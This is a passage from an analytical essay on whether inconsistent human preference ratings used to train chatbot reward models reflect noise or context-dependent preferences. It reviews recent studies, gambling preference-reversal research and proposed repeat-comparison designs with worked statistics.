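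An annotator's ratings can also change without changing which response she prefers. Suppose Ruth scores two responses at 80 and 60 on Monday, and at 55 and 40 on Thursday. Both scores fell by at least 15 points, so both would count as inconsistent, but she prefers the same response on both days. If her scores instead went from 70 and 68 to 67 and 69, neither would count as inconsistent, even though her preference reversed. The 15-point rule can therefore overstate or understate how often pairwise choices reverse.

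### How many pairs per person?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that 91 per cent of PluriHarms annotators had at least one inconsistent pair, compared with 26.6 per cent in PRISM. The difference is partly due to the number of pairs per person, because someone who is inconsistent on 35.7 per cent of pairs has a 95 per cent chance of at least one inconsistency in seven pairs.

To remove this effect, Ghafouri and colleagues computed the share of inconsistent pairs for each annotator and took the median. The median was 36.7 per cent for PluriHarms and 56.4 per cent for PRISM, which reverses the order of the two datasets. The PRISM median is much higher than the 19.9 per cent reported for the same dataset, apparently because the two figures have different denominators. The 136 inconsistent pairs are 19.9 per cent of about 683, but a later table in the same paper lists 43,933 similar pairs at the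 same threshold. Of these, 54.9 per cent are inconsistent, which is close to the median.

The description implies that the larger pool matches prompts alone. If so, it includes pairs where one person scored two different responses to the same prompt, and a 15-point gap between those scores often just reflects a preference for one response. The PluriHarms median is coarse because nobody had more than seven pairs, so a single pair changes a person's rate by at least 14 percentage points.

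### Would filtering out inconsistent annotators help?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects group verdicts on harm. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator who had rated at least five prompts in a theme. The ratio is the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme divided by the variance expected from random sets of their own ratings. A ratio of 1 means the annotator's ratings within a theme are no more alike than their ratings of prompts picked at random. The average was below 1, which is evidence that most annotators were not rating at random.

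The annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators who voted by majority on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out the high-ratio annotators flips the verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. In their appendix, they count 17 prompts that flip when only the low-ratio annotators vote and 11 that flip when only the high-ratio annotators vote, but don't show how they calculated the percentage.

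The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it doesn't measure how often an annotator reverses her rating when she sees the same prompt again. An annotator who finds one privacy question harmless and another dangerous gets a higher ratio than one who gives both the same score, even if she would repeat every rating exactly a week later. A filter based on this ratio could therefore remove people for drawing distinctions between prompts, which makes it poorly suited to finding contextual preferences.

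Annotators who rate near the top of the scale also have little room to be inconsistent. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five prompts in a theme at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. A stricter one rates each prompt 40 points higher, up to the maximum of 100, which gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance falls from 250 to 80, although they agree about which prompts are worse. If half of each person's ratings are zeros for harmless prompts and the other half look like these five, the ratios are about 0.25 and 0.04. Strictness alone can therefore make an annotator look more consistent, and may explain some of the correlation of −0.65 that Ghafouri and colleagues found between the ratio and average harm ratings.

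The simulation also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen halves of the annotators. That comparison matters because some prompts have average scores near 50, and any change of panel would flip a few of their verdicts. There is no independent standard for which verdict is right, either. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

In the statistical model of the ratio, differences between themes account for more than four times as much variance as differences between annotators (0.036 against 0.008). Annotators' age, education, politics and other traits predict almost nothing. So developers can't expect to solve the problem by finding and removing a few bad annotators, because how much a person's ratings vary depends more on the theme than on the person.

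### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues give two arguments against the simplest explanation for the contradictions, which is that people weren't paying attention. The first is that PluriHarms had already excluded anyone who failed attention checks, and the remaining annotators rated clear-cut prompts sensibly while still giving very different scores to reworded ones. The second is that inattention would not explain why the contradictions in PRISM took different forms for greetings and for political questions. The first argument is fairly good evidence against general carelessness, though a person who passes a check can still skim a later item. The second is weaker because of the circular sorting.

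Random errors cancel out when developers average many choices, but systematic effects of wording do not. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that reward models already allow for noise, though they agree that developers could extend the noise models. To the objection that chatbots trained on this feedback work well in practice, they offer several possible explanations, including that the errors are harmless in typical use or that the evaluations share the flaws of the training data, but they don't claim to know which is right. They also concede that their data can't show how common invalid responses are, and claim only that some responses are not preferences.

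Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough for a rough check but not for a precise error rate. If Ruth agrees with herself on 68 per cent of 20 repeats, her true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 48 to 88 per cent.

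Repeats alone also can't identify a contextual preference. Ghafouri and colleagues propose other checks, including cross-item consistency, which is the correlation between a person's answers to different items about the same underlying value. If an analyst applied it to Ruth's taste for brevity, her preferences on the cup and ferritin questions would fail, because she wants a short answer to one and a long answer to the other. The check is valid only if a real preference stays the same in every context, which is the assumption in question.

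### A design that could separate them

A better study would have each person make several comparisons in each context and repeat some of them. Ruth might compare a short and a long response to each of ten factual prompts and ten explanatory ones, with the two responses otherwise as alike as possible. A week later, she would repeat five comparisons of each kind. She would then have made 30 judgments about one attribute, whereas participants in the memory study gave about nine usable judgments each.

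Each session should mix factual and explanatory prompts. If Ruth judges all the factual ones on Monday and all the explanatory ones on Thursday, the analyst can't tell a difference between contexts from a change in her mood. The responses should also swap sides on half of the repeats, to reveal whether she always picks the one on the left. If she does, her choices will match every time the sides stay the same and never when they swap. Ruth should be able to answer "about the same", so that indifference doesn't look like a reversal. The analyst should decide which prompts count as factual before seeing her choices.

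Suppose she chooses as follows in the first round.

| Kind of prompt | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 9 | 1 |
| Explanatory | 2 | 8 |

She picks the short response 11 times out of 20. If her probability of doing so were the same for both kinds of prompt, we would expect 5.5 short choices and 4.5 long ones in each row. The G statistic measures how far the observed counts O are from the expected counts E, by adding up O ln(O/E) over the four cells and doubling the total:

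$$G = 2\left[9\ln\tfrac{9}{5.5} + 1\ln\tfrac{1}{4.5} + 2\ln\tfrac{2}{5.5} + 8\ln\tfrac{8}{4.5}\right] \approx 11.0$$

This is twice the drop in total loss when a model has a separate probability for Ruth in each context instead of a single one. The model with two probabilities has one extra number to fit, so we compare G with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If context made no difference, a value at least this large would occur with probability about 0.001. The chi-squared distribution is only approximate for small counts, but Fisher's exact test also gives a low probability, about 0.005, so a single probability explains her choices poorly.

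The pattern is also easy to see without a test. Ruth's choices are opposed in 20 per cent of pairs of factual prompts, 36 per cent of pairs of explanatory prompts, and 74 per cent of pairs with one prompt of each kind.

But a significant G doesn't prove that her taste reverses. Suppose she always prefers short responses but finds the explanatory prompts so tiring that she chooses almost at random. She might then pick the short response on 9 of 10 factual prompts and 5 of 10 explanatory ones, which gives G ≈ 4.1 and p ≈ 0.04. Only her error rate has changed with the context. Errors of this kind can pull her choices towards an even split, but they can't produce a lasting majority for the long response.

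To show a reversal, we also need evidence that she prefers the long response on explanatory prompts. Choosing the short one on only 2 of 10 is borderline evidence, because the probability of two or fewer heads in ten coin tosses is 0.055. Choosing it on 4 of 20 would be much more convincing, because the corresponding probability is 0.006. If her second answers to the explanatory prompts mostly match her first ones, that is also evidence that she wasn't choosing at random.

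When many people are tested, some will look contextual by chance. Among 1,000 annotators whose tastes don't depend on context, about 50 would appear contextual in a test at the 0.05 level. To test whether anyone in a group has contextual preferences, an analyst can add up everyone's G values and degrees of freedom. For 40 people with no contextual preferences, the G values should add up to about 40.

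### Predicting choices on new prompts

A stronger test is whether the pattern predicts Ruth's choices on new prompts. The analyst fixes the rule "short for factual prompts, long for explanatory ones", then collects 20 new comparisons. If her taste does reverse and her error rate is 20 per cent, the rule should be right about 16 times and "always short" about 10 times. If she actually prefers short responses everywhere, the two scores should swap.

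Testing on new prompts guards against choosing a context that fits an annotator's preferences only by chance. Ruth's first 20 prompts differ in topic, difficulty, urgency and many other ways, so an analyst who tries enough ways of dividing them will find one that fits her choices. With 50 unrelated divisions, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 92 per cent even if none of them affects her choices. A division found this way will usually fail to predict her choices on new prompts.

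The fitted probabilities are too extreme even if the preference is real. On the original 20 choices, using separate probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 instead of a single probability of 0.55 reduces the average loss from 0.69 to 0.41 nats. If the annotator's true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the expected losses on new prompts are 0.70 for the single probability and 0.52 for the separate ones, so context still helps, but by less. If her true probability is 0.55 everywhere, the expected loss is 1.04 with the separate probabilities and 0.69 with the single one.

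The comparison should also include a model that takes the prompt into account but not the person. If nearly everyone wants short answers to factual prompts, a shared reward model can predict Ruth's choices on those prompts. Her preference still depends on context, but it gives no reason to build a personalised model. Personalisation is worthwhile only if adding her earlier choices improves the predictions beyond what other people's choices allow.

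### When both tests mislead

A habit can pass both tests. Suppose Ruth can't judge whether an explanation is correct and picks the longer one because it looks more thorough. Her choices will differ between contexts, she will repeat them a week later, and a model will predict them well on new prompts. But she might choose differently if she knew the longer explanation was wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgments, which could uncover such a habit. Experiments on what people notice when they choose could also help.

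A real preference can also fail both tests if nobody recorded the context that matters, as with Ruth's appointment with her doctor. If she wants long explanations on half the days and short ones on the rest, her choices across days look like those of a person with no preference. A developer who treats her reversals as noise would discard the real preference she has each day.

Asking annotators to repeat a comparison on the same day could tell the two apart. If her circumstances stayed the same and her error rate were 20 per cent, Ruth would agree with herself 68 per cent of the time, while someone with no preference would still do so only 50 per cent of the time. But people are more likely to remember a choice they made a few hours ago, which would raise agreement in both cases.

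## Do choices about length and interaction change with the prompt?

Choices about length and interaction may well change with the prompt, but the evidence is thin. Six papers from 2025 and 2026 contain relevant data. None shows the same person reliably switching between short and long answers, or between questions and direct answers, as the context changes. Some compare only averages over people. Others follow the same people across contexts but collect too little data from each person in each context to distinguish a reversal from chance.

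### One user in two conversations

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *P-GenRM* that someone might want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in a casual setting. This reversal on length is plausible, but they offer it as an illustration, without data. Their appendix uses two queries from one real user to show how a single person's preferences differ between scenarios. One is a request for music recommendations, and the other is about whether people are really responsible for their immoral actions. For each query, a language model read some of the user's past choices and wrote a description of the user, with weights for scoring new responses.

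| Criterion | Weight for the music query | Weight for the moral query |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30 | 30 |
| Factual accuracy | 20 | 25 |
| Clarity | 15 | 20 |
| Creativity | 10 | – |
| Diversity of ideas | 10 | – |
| Philosophical openness | – | 15 |
| Values | 10 | 5 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |

All the weights in both columns are positive, so they can't represent a user who likes an attribute in one scenario and dislikes it in the other. A reversal on length could appear only in the written descriptions, and none does. For the moral query, the language model wrote that the user prefers concise answers, but its evidence was a conversation about music, in which the user chose a short reply asking about genre over a longer one. The chosen reply was both shorter and a question, so the choice doesn't show which attribute mattered. For the music query, the model wrote that the user had chosen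 some replies that asked clarifying questions and others that listed songs.

The two descriptions are also weak evidence of any change in taste, because they are a language model's summaries and not recorded choices. The model is instructed to fit its conclusions to the current scenario, so the weights could differ even for a user whose tastes never change. It normally sees only three randomly chosen past choices, and Zhang and colleagues average several analyses of the same query because a single one is noisy. To show that the topic changed the weights, they would need to compare the difference between the two columns with the spread among repeated analyses of one query. The moral analysis is also inconsistent, since the user's weight on values "jumps to 30" for ethical topics in the text, but the final weight is 5, half the figure for music.

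### Individual and average rankings

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type a prompt and vote on replies from two anonymous language models. Of the 13,383 users in the dataset, 115 had voted at least 25 times. The researchers ranked the language models separately for each of these 115 users, first with Bradley–Terry scores and then with Elo ratings, a method from chess that adjusts two competitors' ratings after every result. They then calculated the correlation between each user's ranking and the one based on everyone's votes. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

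| Method | Mean correlation | Range across users | Users with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.04 | −0.55 to 0.75 | 9.6% |
| Elo | 0.43 | −0.32 to 0.90 | 42.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that most users' preferences differ greatly from the average, and that Bradley–Terry may capture individual differences that Elo smooths away. But they had few votes per user. Users submitted 59 different queries on average, and the dataset covers 20 language models. With one vote per query and two models per vote, each model appears about six times in the average user's record.

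As a rough calculation, suppose that all 115 users share the same ranking and that a model one standard deviation above average beats an average model 65 per cent of the time. A ranking based on six votes per model would then have a correlation of only about 0.56 with the true one. For a user with the minimum of 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.41. The Elo figure of 0.43 is therefore close to what we would expect if the users didn't differ at all. If the models differed twice as much in strength, the expected correlations would be about 0.6 to 0.8, and real differences between users could explain more of the low Elo figure.

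Few votes are a less convincing explanation for the Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04, which is far below 0.41. But both methods used the same votes, and the Elo correlation would also be near zero if those votes had nothing to do with the common ranking. So the 0.04 probably has more to do with how Bradley–Terry scores behave on sparse data than with the users' tastes. For example, the standard fit has no finite score for a model that wins or loses all its votes, which happens a quarter of the time when an average model gets three votes. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since such models should still mostly end up near the correct end of the ranking.

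Splitting each user's votes in half would be a good check. If the rankings from the two halves of Ruth's votes agree with each other more than with a ranking from an equal-sized set of other people's votes, she has a ranking of her own.

Even then, Ruth might not have unusual tastes. Users of the site write their own prompts, so if Ruth asks mostly about code and Anders asks mostly for poems, they could rank the models differently even if they would agree about every answer. Gârbacea and colleagues analyse what each user asks about, but they average a user's queries into one topic profile and give the user one ranking of models. To test whether a user's preferences reverse between prompts, they would have to compare Ruth's votes on code with her own votes on poems, and compare responses by an attribute such as length instead of by which model wrote them.

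### When opposite tastes cancel

Eldagla and colleagues directly tested whether length predicts preference, as a check on their other results. In Community Alignment, word count alone predicted 50.83 per cent of 66,540 held-out choices, and character count predicted 49.58 per cent. They conclude that length doesn't predict preference. That is nearly true of the pooled choices, but very different sets of tastes could produce the same figures.

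Suppose that half of the prompts are factual and half explanatory, and that people who care about length choose the response whose length they prefer 80 per cent of the time. An analyst could predict their choices with one length rule for everyone, one for each person, one for each kind of prompt, or one for each person on each kind of prompt.

| What people want | One rule for everyone | One per person | One per kind of prompt | One per person and kind |
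|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about length | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half always want short answers, half always long ones | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone wants short facts and long explanations | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Half want short facts and long explanations, half the opposite | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The published baseline fills in only the first column, which is the same in all four rows, but the rows require different reward models. A shared model is enough if everyone wants short facts and long explanations, but not if people's preferences reverse in opposite directions when the prompt changes. The responses in most pairs may also have been too similar in length for anyone to care.

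The dataset probably contains enough choices to separate some of these cases. If the 66,540 pairs came from the 941 users in the same analysis, each user judged about 71 on average. Someone who picks the longer response 80 per cent of the time would do so in about 57 of 71 pairs, while someone indifferent to length would rarely do so in more than 44. An analyst could therefore find people with strong, fixed tastes by counting their choices. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from fitting weights to individual users, which is some evidence that such people are uncommon. To find reversals, the analyst would also have to sort the prompts by kind and count each person's choices within each kind.

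### Clarifying questions

Ruth wants to be asked about her budget before she gets a travel plan, but she wants the fix for a code error immediately. An experiment on this would offer the same people both clarifying questions and immediate answers for each kind of task. A related study, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), examined how clarifying questions affect what people do with the answer that follows.

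In the study, 180 people each worked through three everyday decisions with a chatbot, from a set of six that included renting a flat, buying earbuds and planning a trip to New York. For half of the participants, the chatbot always asked two questions before answering, and for the other half it always answered immediately. Each person saw one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them, such as by suggesting a lock with a two-week delivery time when it had to be installed within a week. Participants either accepted the answer unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed.

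| Answers accepted unchanged | After two questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 46% |
| Answers that met every requirement | 76% | 61% |
| Answers that broke a requirement | 52% | 39% |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied, and they spent less time reading the answer (55 seconds on average, compared with 81). So on average, questions made people more willing to accept the answer.

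But nobody in the experiment chose between a question and a direct answer. Each person did several tasks, either always with questions or always without them, so the data can't show whether anyone would want questions for one task and not for another. Unlike Ruth's code error, all six tasks were also decisions in which personal preferences matter, which is where questions should help most.

The experiment wasn't designed to find a reversal in the averages either. The statistical model allows acceptance rates to differ between scenarios, but it estimates a single effect of asking questions for all six. With 45 answers per scenario in each group, a separate estimate for one scenario would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so even a moderate reversal could go unnoticed.

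The people who were asked questions may have accepted more answers because the chatbot adapted its answers to what they told it, while the other group got options picked at random. But they were also readier to accept answers that broke a requirement, especially when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. They accepted 60 per cent of those answers unchanged, compared with 43 per cent when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange itself may make people feel understood, and therefore less inclined to check.

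An annotator's preference could also depend on whether she judges the next reply or the whole conversation. Suppose Ruth is choosing between a question about her budget and a complete travel plan. If she sees only these two replies, she has to guess how good the plan that follows the question will be, and she might well choose the complete plan. If she read both conversations to the end, she might prefer the one that began with the question. She would then appear to have reversed her preference about questions, although she had judged two different things. The participants in the experiment judged the answer after the exchange was over, so we can't infer from their acceptance rates how they would have compared the first replies.

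Some evaluations of whole conversations fix each user's preference in advance. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates users with a language model and assigns each user one of 31 settings, such as how often an agent should ask for confirmation. The simulated user expresses that preference throughout the conversation. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can infer a stable preference, but it provides no evidence that real people have one.

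### Refusals

Refusing a request is another way of responding without giving a direct answer. In an experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people in the United States rated how a chatbot handled requests that could be innocent or harmful. Each person played both kinds of user. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone who wanted to rework the jokes to offend people. The chatbot either complied fully or used one of four refusal styles:

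- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- an offer of related information instead
- "partial compliance", a vague answer that never openly refuses

The participants gave 3,840 sets of ratings, scoring qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration on seven-point scales. On average, they liked full compliance best, whichever motive they were assigned. Partial compliance was the best-liked type of refusal under both motives, and it lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

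The motive on its own explained almost none of the variation in ratings, but participants disliked refusals more when they were playing a malicious user, especially for partial compliance. The context changed how strong the average preference was, but not which refusal ranked first.

That result is about averages. Each person rated responses under both motives but saw each refusal style only once, so under only one motive. If Ruth likes an explanation when her motive is innocent and a vague answer when it isn't, we couldn't tell from her ratings. Opposite reversals in other people could also cancel hers in the average. And since the participants were playing a part, their ratings may reflect how they imagined a malicious user would feel. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether people stayed in role.

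### Differences between tasks

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) follows individuals more closely than the other studies do, but it is also one of the smallest, with 12 participants. They used a system that builds a small on-screen tool from a written request and adds marks where the user might want something different, such as a question to answer or a set of alternative layouts. Each person did one learning task, one writing task and one planning task. Overall, they responded to 139 of the 330 marks they saw.

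Kim and colleagues report that these responses varied more between users than between tasks. This does not establish that each person's preferences are stable across tasks, because a comparison of averages can miss a reversal. Suppose Ruth answers 80 per cent of the questions in planning tasks and 20 per cent in learning tasks, while Anders does the opposite. Both people and both tasks average 50 per cent, even though each person's behaviour depends strongly on the task. Repeated sessions would reveal this pattern, but each person did each type of task only once, so an unusual planning session could be due to the type of task, the particular request or the person's mood that day.

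The interviews contain more direct evidence that people's wishes change with context. One participant wanted the marks to disappear after he had made a request but to stay if he didn't like the result, and noted that these wishes conflicted. Another said it would have been annoying to be asked as insistently at the end as at the beginning. Both described wanting different things at different stages of the same task, which a fixed preference for more or fewer questions can't represent. But these are stated wishes, and nobody tested whether people's choices would match them.

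The same interviews suggest that some preferences depend more on context than others. How unfinished people wanted the interface to look depended on the task and its stage, while how proactive they wanted the system to be differed more from person to person. If preferences about chatbot responses follow the same pattern, one fixed weight might work for Ruth's taste for initiative but not for her taste for polish. This is only a hypothesis, since the study had 12 participants.

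Participants also said that 63 per cent of the 169 preferences they rated had emerged when they saw the mark, rather than already being on their minds. Someone who first thinks about an attribute when asked may answer differently the next time, even if the context is the same. In a three-day follow-up with only three people, Kim and colleagues found that participants' preferences about how the system should ask them became more settled with use.

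### What is missing

All six papers fall short of the design described earlier, in which the same people make several choices about one attribute in each context.

| Evidence | People | Does it follow a person across contexts? | What stops it from showing a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, two queries | 1 | Yes | A language model's summaries, with no new choices |
| Gârbacea and colleagues, model rankings | 115 | No, all of a user's votes go into one ranking | Compares models, not attributes |
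| Eldagla and colleagues, length baseline | Probably 941 | No, pools everyone's choices | No breakdown by person or prompt |
| Zheng and colleagues, clarifying questions | 180 | Yes, over three tasks | Each person always got questions or never did |
| Zheng and colleagues, refusals | 480 | Yes, over two motives | Each person saw each refusal style once |
| Kim and colleagues, interfaces | 12 | Yes, over three tasks | One session per type of task |

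Analysts could start with choices already recorded. The most active person in the Chatbot Arena study submitted 380 queries. If 100 of them were about code and 100 asked for explanations, and the responses often differed clearly in length, there would be enough votes to see whether that person favours short answers about code and long explanations. Most of the 115 users submitted far fewer queries, and their response pairs would differ in many ways besides length, so a firm answer would still require new data.

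## What makes the same person choose differently?

Ruth might have a good reason to choose a short answer once and a long one the next time. She might also be reacting to how someone asked the question, or reading carelessly. A developer who knows the cause can decide whether to build the reversal into the reward model, change the questions or discard the choice. For several of these causes, the best evidence comes from gambling experiments or personality research, because few researchers have studied them in chatbot feedback.

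### Tasks call for different answers

The same wishes can lead to different choices on different tasks. Suppose Ruth gives a response 1 point for each useful sentence and subtracts 0.25 for every sentence she reads.

| Prompt | Response | Sentences | Useful sentences | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cup | Short | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| US cup | Long | 5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Ferritin | Short | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
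| Ferritin | Long | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

Ruth weighs usefulness against reading time the same way on both prompts, but the short answer scores 1 higher for the cup and the long one scores 1 higher for ferritin.

The studies of length and clarifying questions described earlier don't test this explanation directly, but it requires few assumptions about people. If it is the cause, most people should reverse their choices on the same prompts, because other people who look up a unit conversion also need just one number. Ruth's choices should also pass the earlier tests with repeated comparisons and new prompts.

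### The person's circumstances differ

How long an answer should be also depends on the reader. A haematologist already knows what ferritin is, and after a year of blood tests Ruth might too. She may also have less time than usual, or want the answer for a friend. If nobody records these circumstances, they become hidden context.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much people vary between situations. Their dataset, Chameleon, contains three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum. They extracted features from every post with two tools, one that looks up words in dictionaries and one that uses the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o then answered 171 questionnaire items as if it were the post's author, which produced scores on 26 scales, such as anxiety, need for security and willingness to gamble.

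The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between people. It averaged 0.26 with one tool and 0.28 with the other. They conclude that 72 to 74 per cent of the variance comes from differences within the same person, so the situation matters two to three times as much as the person. If the same were true of preferences, a fixed profile of Ruth would miss most of what determines her choices.

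However, the within-person share also includes measurement error, which appears to be large. When both tools scored the same posts on the same scale, their scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. If the tools measured the same thing equally well and made unrelated errors, only about 6 per cent of the variance would reflect what they both measured. Harry and colleagues reply that a post's whole profile of 26 scores correlates at 0.71 between the tools. But most people score much higher on kindness than on gambling whatever they write about, which could produce a high correlation even if neither tool could tell one post from another.

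The way they calculated the variance may matter even more. They acknowledge that their estimate of the variance between people includes sampling error. If they used the variance of each user's three-post average without correcting for this, random scores would give almost the same result. The average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score, so the intraclass correlation would be

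$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = 0.25$$

The reported values for individual scales run from 0.25 to 0.31. With 1,667 users, random scores would put nearly every scale in a narrower range, between 0.23 and 0.27, although Harry and colleagues argue that noise would have produced a wider spread. If they did make this calculation, the average of 0.27 for the combined scores means that stable differences account for only about 4 per cent of the variance. The other 96 per cent would be an unknown mixture of changing states and error.

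The scores do contain some information. Harry and colleagues predicted, for example, that posts in a depression forum would score higher on neuroticism and posts in a personal finance forum higher on achievement. The scores from both tools matched all five predictions of this kind. But subtracting each forum's average from its posts' scores hardly changed the intraclass correlation, from 0.273 to 0.266. If differences between forums caused much of the variation within people, the correlation should have risen.

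Even with perfect scores, we could not tell which responses people prefer, because nobody in the study chose between two answers. Ruth could sound frightened in one post and confident in another, and still want a five-paragraph answer about ferritin both times.

Repeating a comparison on the same day could help reveal an unrecorded circumstance. Asking Ruth what she needs the answer for would test this more directly. If her choices are consistent for each purpose, the developer can record the purpose as part of the context.

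### The longer response differs in other ways

Two responses rarely differ only in length. The longer one may also be more accurate, warmer or easier to scan, and Ruth may be choosing it for that reason. Her preference for length can then seem to reverse between prompts even though she consistently values the same other quality, as in the earlier example of fixed weights.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferred and rejected responses in 49,865 human votes on the Arena site. The preferred responses were longer on average (192 words against 160) and more likely to contain lists (39 per cent against 32) and bold text (7.6 per cent against 4.5). These averages don't show whether voters wanted more words, clearer formatting or better content. They also pool many people, so they don't show that anyone's preferences changed between prompts.

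In the Community Alignment dataset, by contrast, word count alone predicted choices barely better than chance. We would expect this if length stands in for a quality that longer responses tend to have in one dataset but not in the other. But the two datasets also differ in their users, prompts and language models, so there could be other explanations.

A better test changes one attribute at a time. Zhang and colleagues removed one kind of formatting from responses that had it, which gave them 200 pairs per pattern that differed only in that formatting. GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time. They didn't show these pairs to people, but the same method would work with annotators.

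Length is harder to isolate than bold text, because cutting a response usually removes information. A researcher could instead add sentences that repeat information already in the response. If Ruth prefers the padded version of an answer about ferritin, she likes length itself or takes it as a sign of effort. If she prefers the original but still chooses long answers elsewhere, she probably likes something else about them. Her apparent reversals on length should then disappear when the responses match in accuracy, tone and formatting.

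### The question format changes the answer

People can also reverse their preference between two options when only the question changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, demonstrated this with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small win, and the other a lower chance of a larger win. For example, one pair consisted of a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 (with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1) and a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 (with a 67 per cent chance of losing $2). The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

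In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students asked a higher price for the riskier one, contradicting their earlier choice.

These answers can't come from a single utility for each bet. If Ruth would sell the safer bet for $4 and the riskier one for $6, they are worth $4 and $6 to her. As long as she prefers more money to less, she should choose the riskier bet.

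| Experiment | People | Pricing question | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier higher | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | Lowest selling price, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| II | 66 | Highest buying price, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| III | 14 | Lowest selling price, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the choices of that type of bet. The difference between the last two columns doesn't rule out that people were just indifferent. In the first experiment, people chose the safer bet 51 per cent of the time and priced the riskier one higher 88 per cent of the time. If they had tossed a coin for every choice, their prices would still have contradicted 88 per cent of the safer choices and 12 per cent of the riskier ones, which is close to the actual result.

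Other evidence does suggest that people weren't indifferent between the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, on a scale from 1 to 4. When people had chosen the safer bet, their average rating was 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if they didn't. In the third experiment, people chose from each pair three times. Before the final choice, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and asked which bet they really wanted to play. People chose the safer bet 48 times, and in 27 of these cases they still asked a higher price for the riskier one.

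Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people set a price. They start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The larger the riskier bet's prize was compared with the safer bet's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes was almost unrelated to their choices (−0.03). The possible loss was strongly related to choices but had no clear effect on prices. People chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when the riskier one had the larger possible loss, and 34 per cent of the time when the safer one did.

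Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the effect again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so it is not limited to students.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Collins and James (2015) report that preference reversals persisted despite the changes in method Grether and Plott tried, but that Cox and Grether made them less frequent in 1996. In some later experiments with repetition and feedback, reversals became about equally common in both directions. Practice may therefore weaken the systematic effect, leaving mostly random errors.

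Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking about a preference should give the same ranking. Slovic (1995) argues from this research, in *The construction of preference*, that when the rankings differ, people are often constructing a preference in order to answer, and the question influences the result. A constructed preference can still carry information about what matters to the person, but a developer can't assume that an annotator already had a ranking and reported it.

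This kind of reversal is different from Ruth's choices about the cup and ferritin. Ruth is choosing between different answers for different purposes, while the bettor faces the same two bets both times and wants the same thing from them. Adding the prompt to the reward model's inputs can account for Ruth's choices but not the bettor's, because only the question format has changed for the bettor. A developer could add the format as an input too, but would then have to decide which format's answers should guide the chatbot.

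Annotators giving feedback on chatbots may score each response separately or pick the better of two. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ratings and rankings often disagree. A disagreement shows that one person reversed only if the same annotator gave both judgments. Equal ratings should also be treated separately, because an annotator who gives two responses 5 out of 7 and then picks one hasn't contradicted herself.

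Later data from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest a similar effect in a language model. When GPT-4 compared responses directly, the ones it preferred were 36 per cent longer on average than the ones it rejected. When a dataset instead based preferences on the average of GPT-4's scores for four qualities, such as truthfulness, the preferred responses were only 13 per cent longer. The researchers suggest that scoring specific qualities makes judgments depend less on format. But the responses came from different sources, and a language model's judgments don't show that people would do the same.

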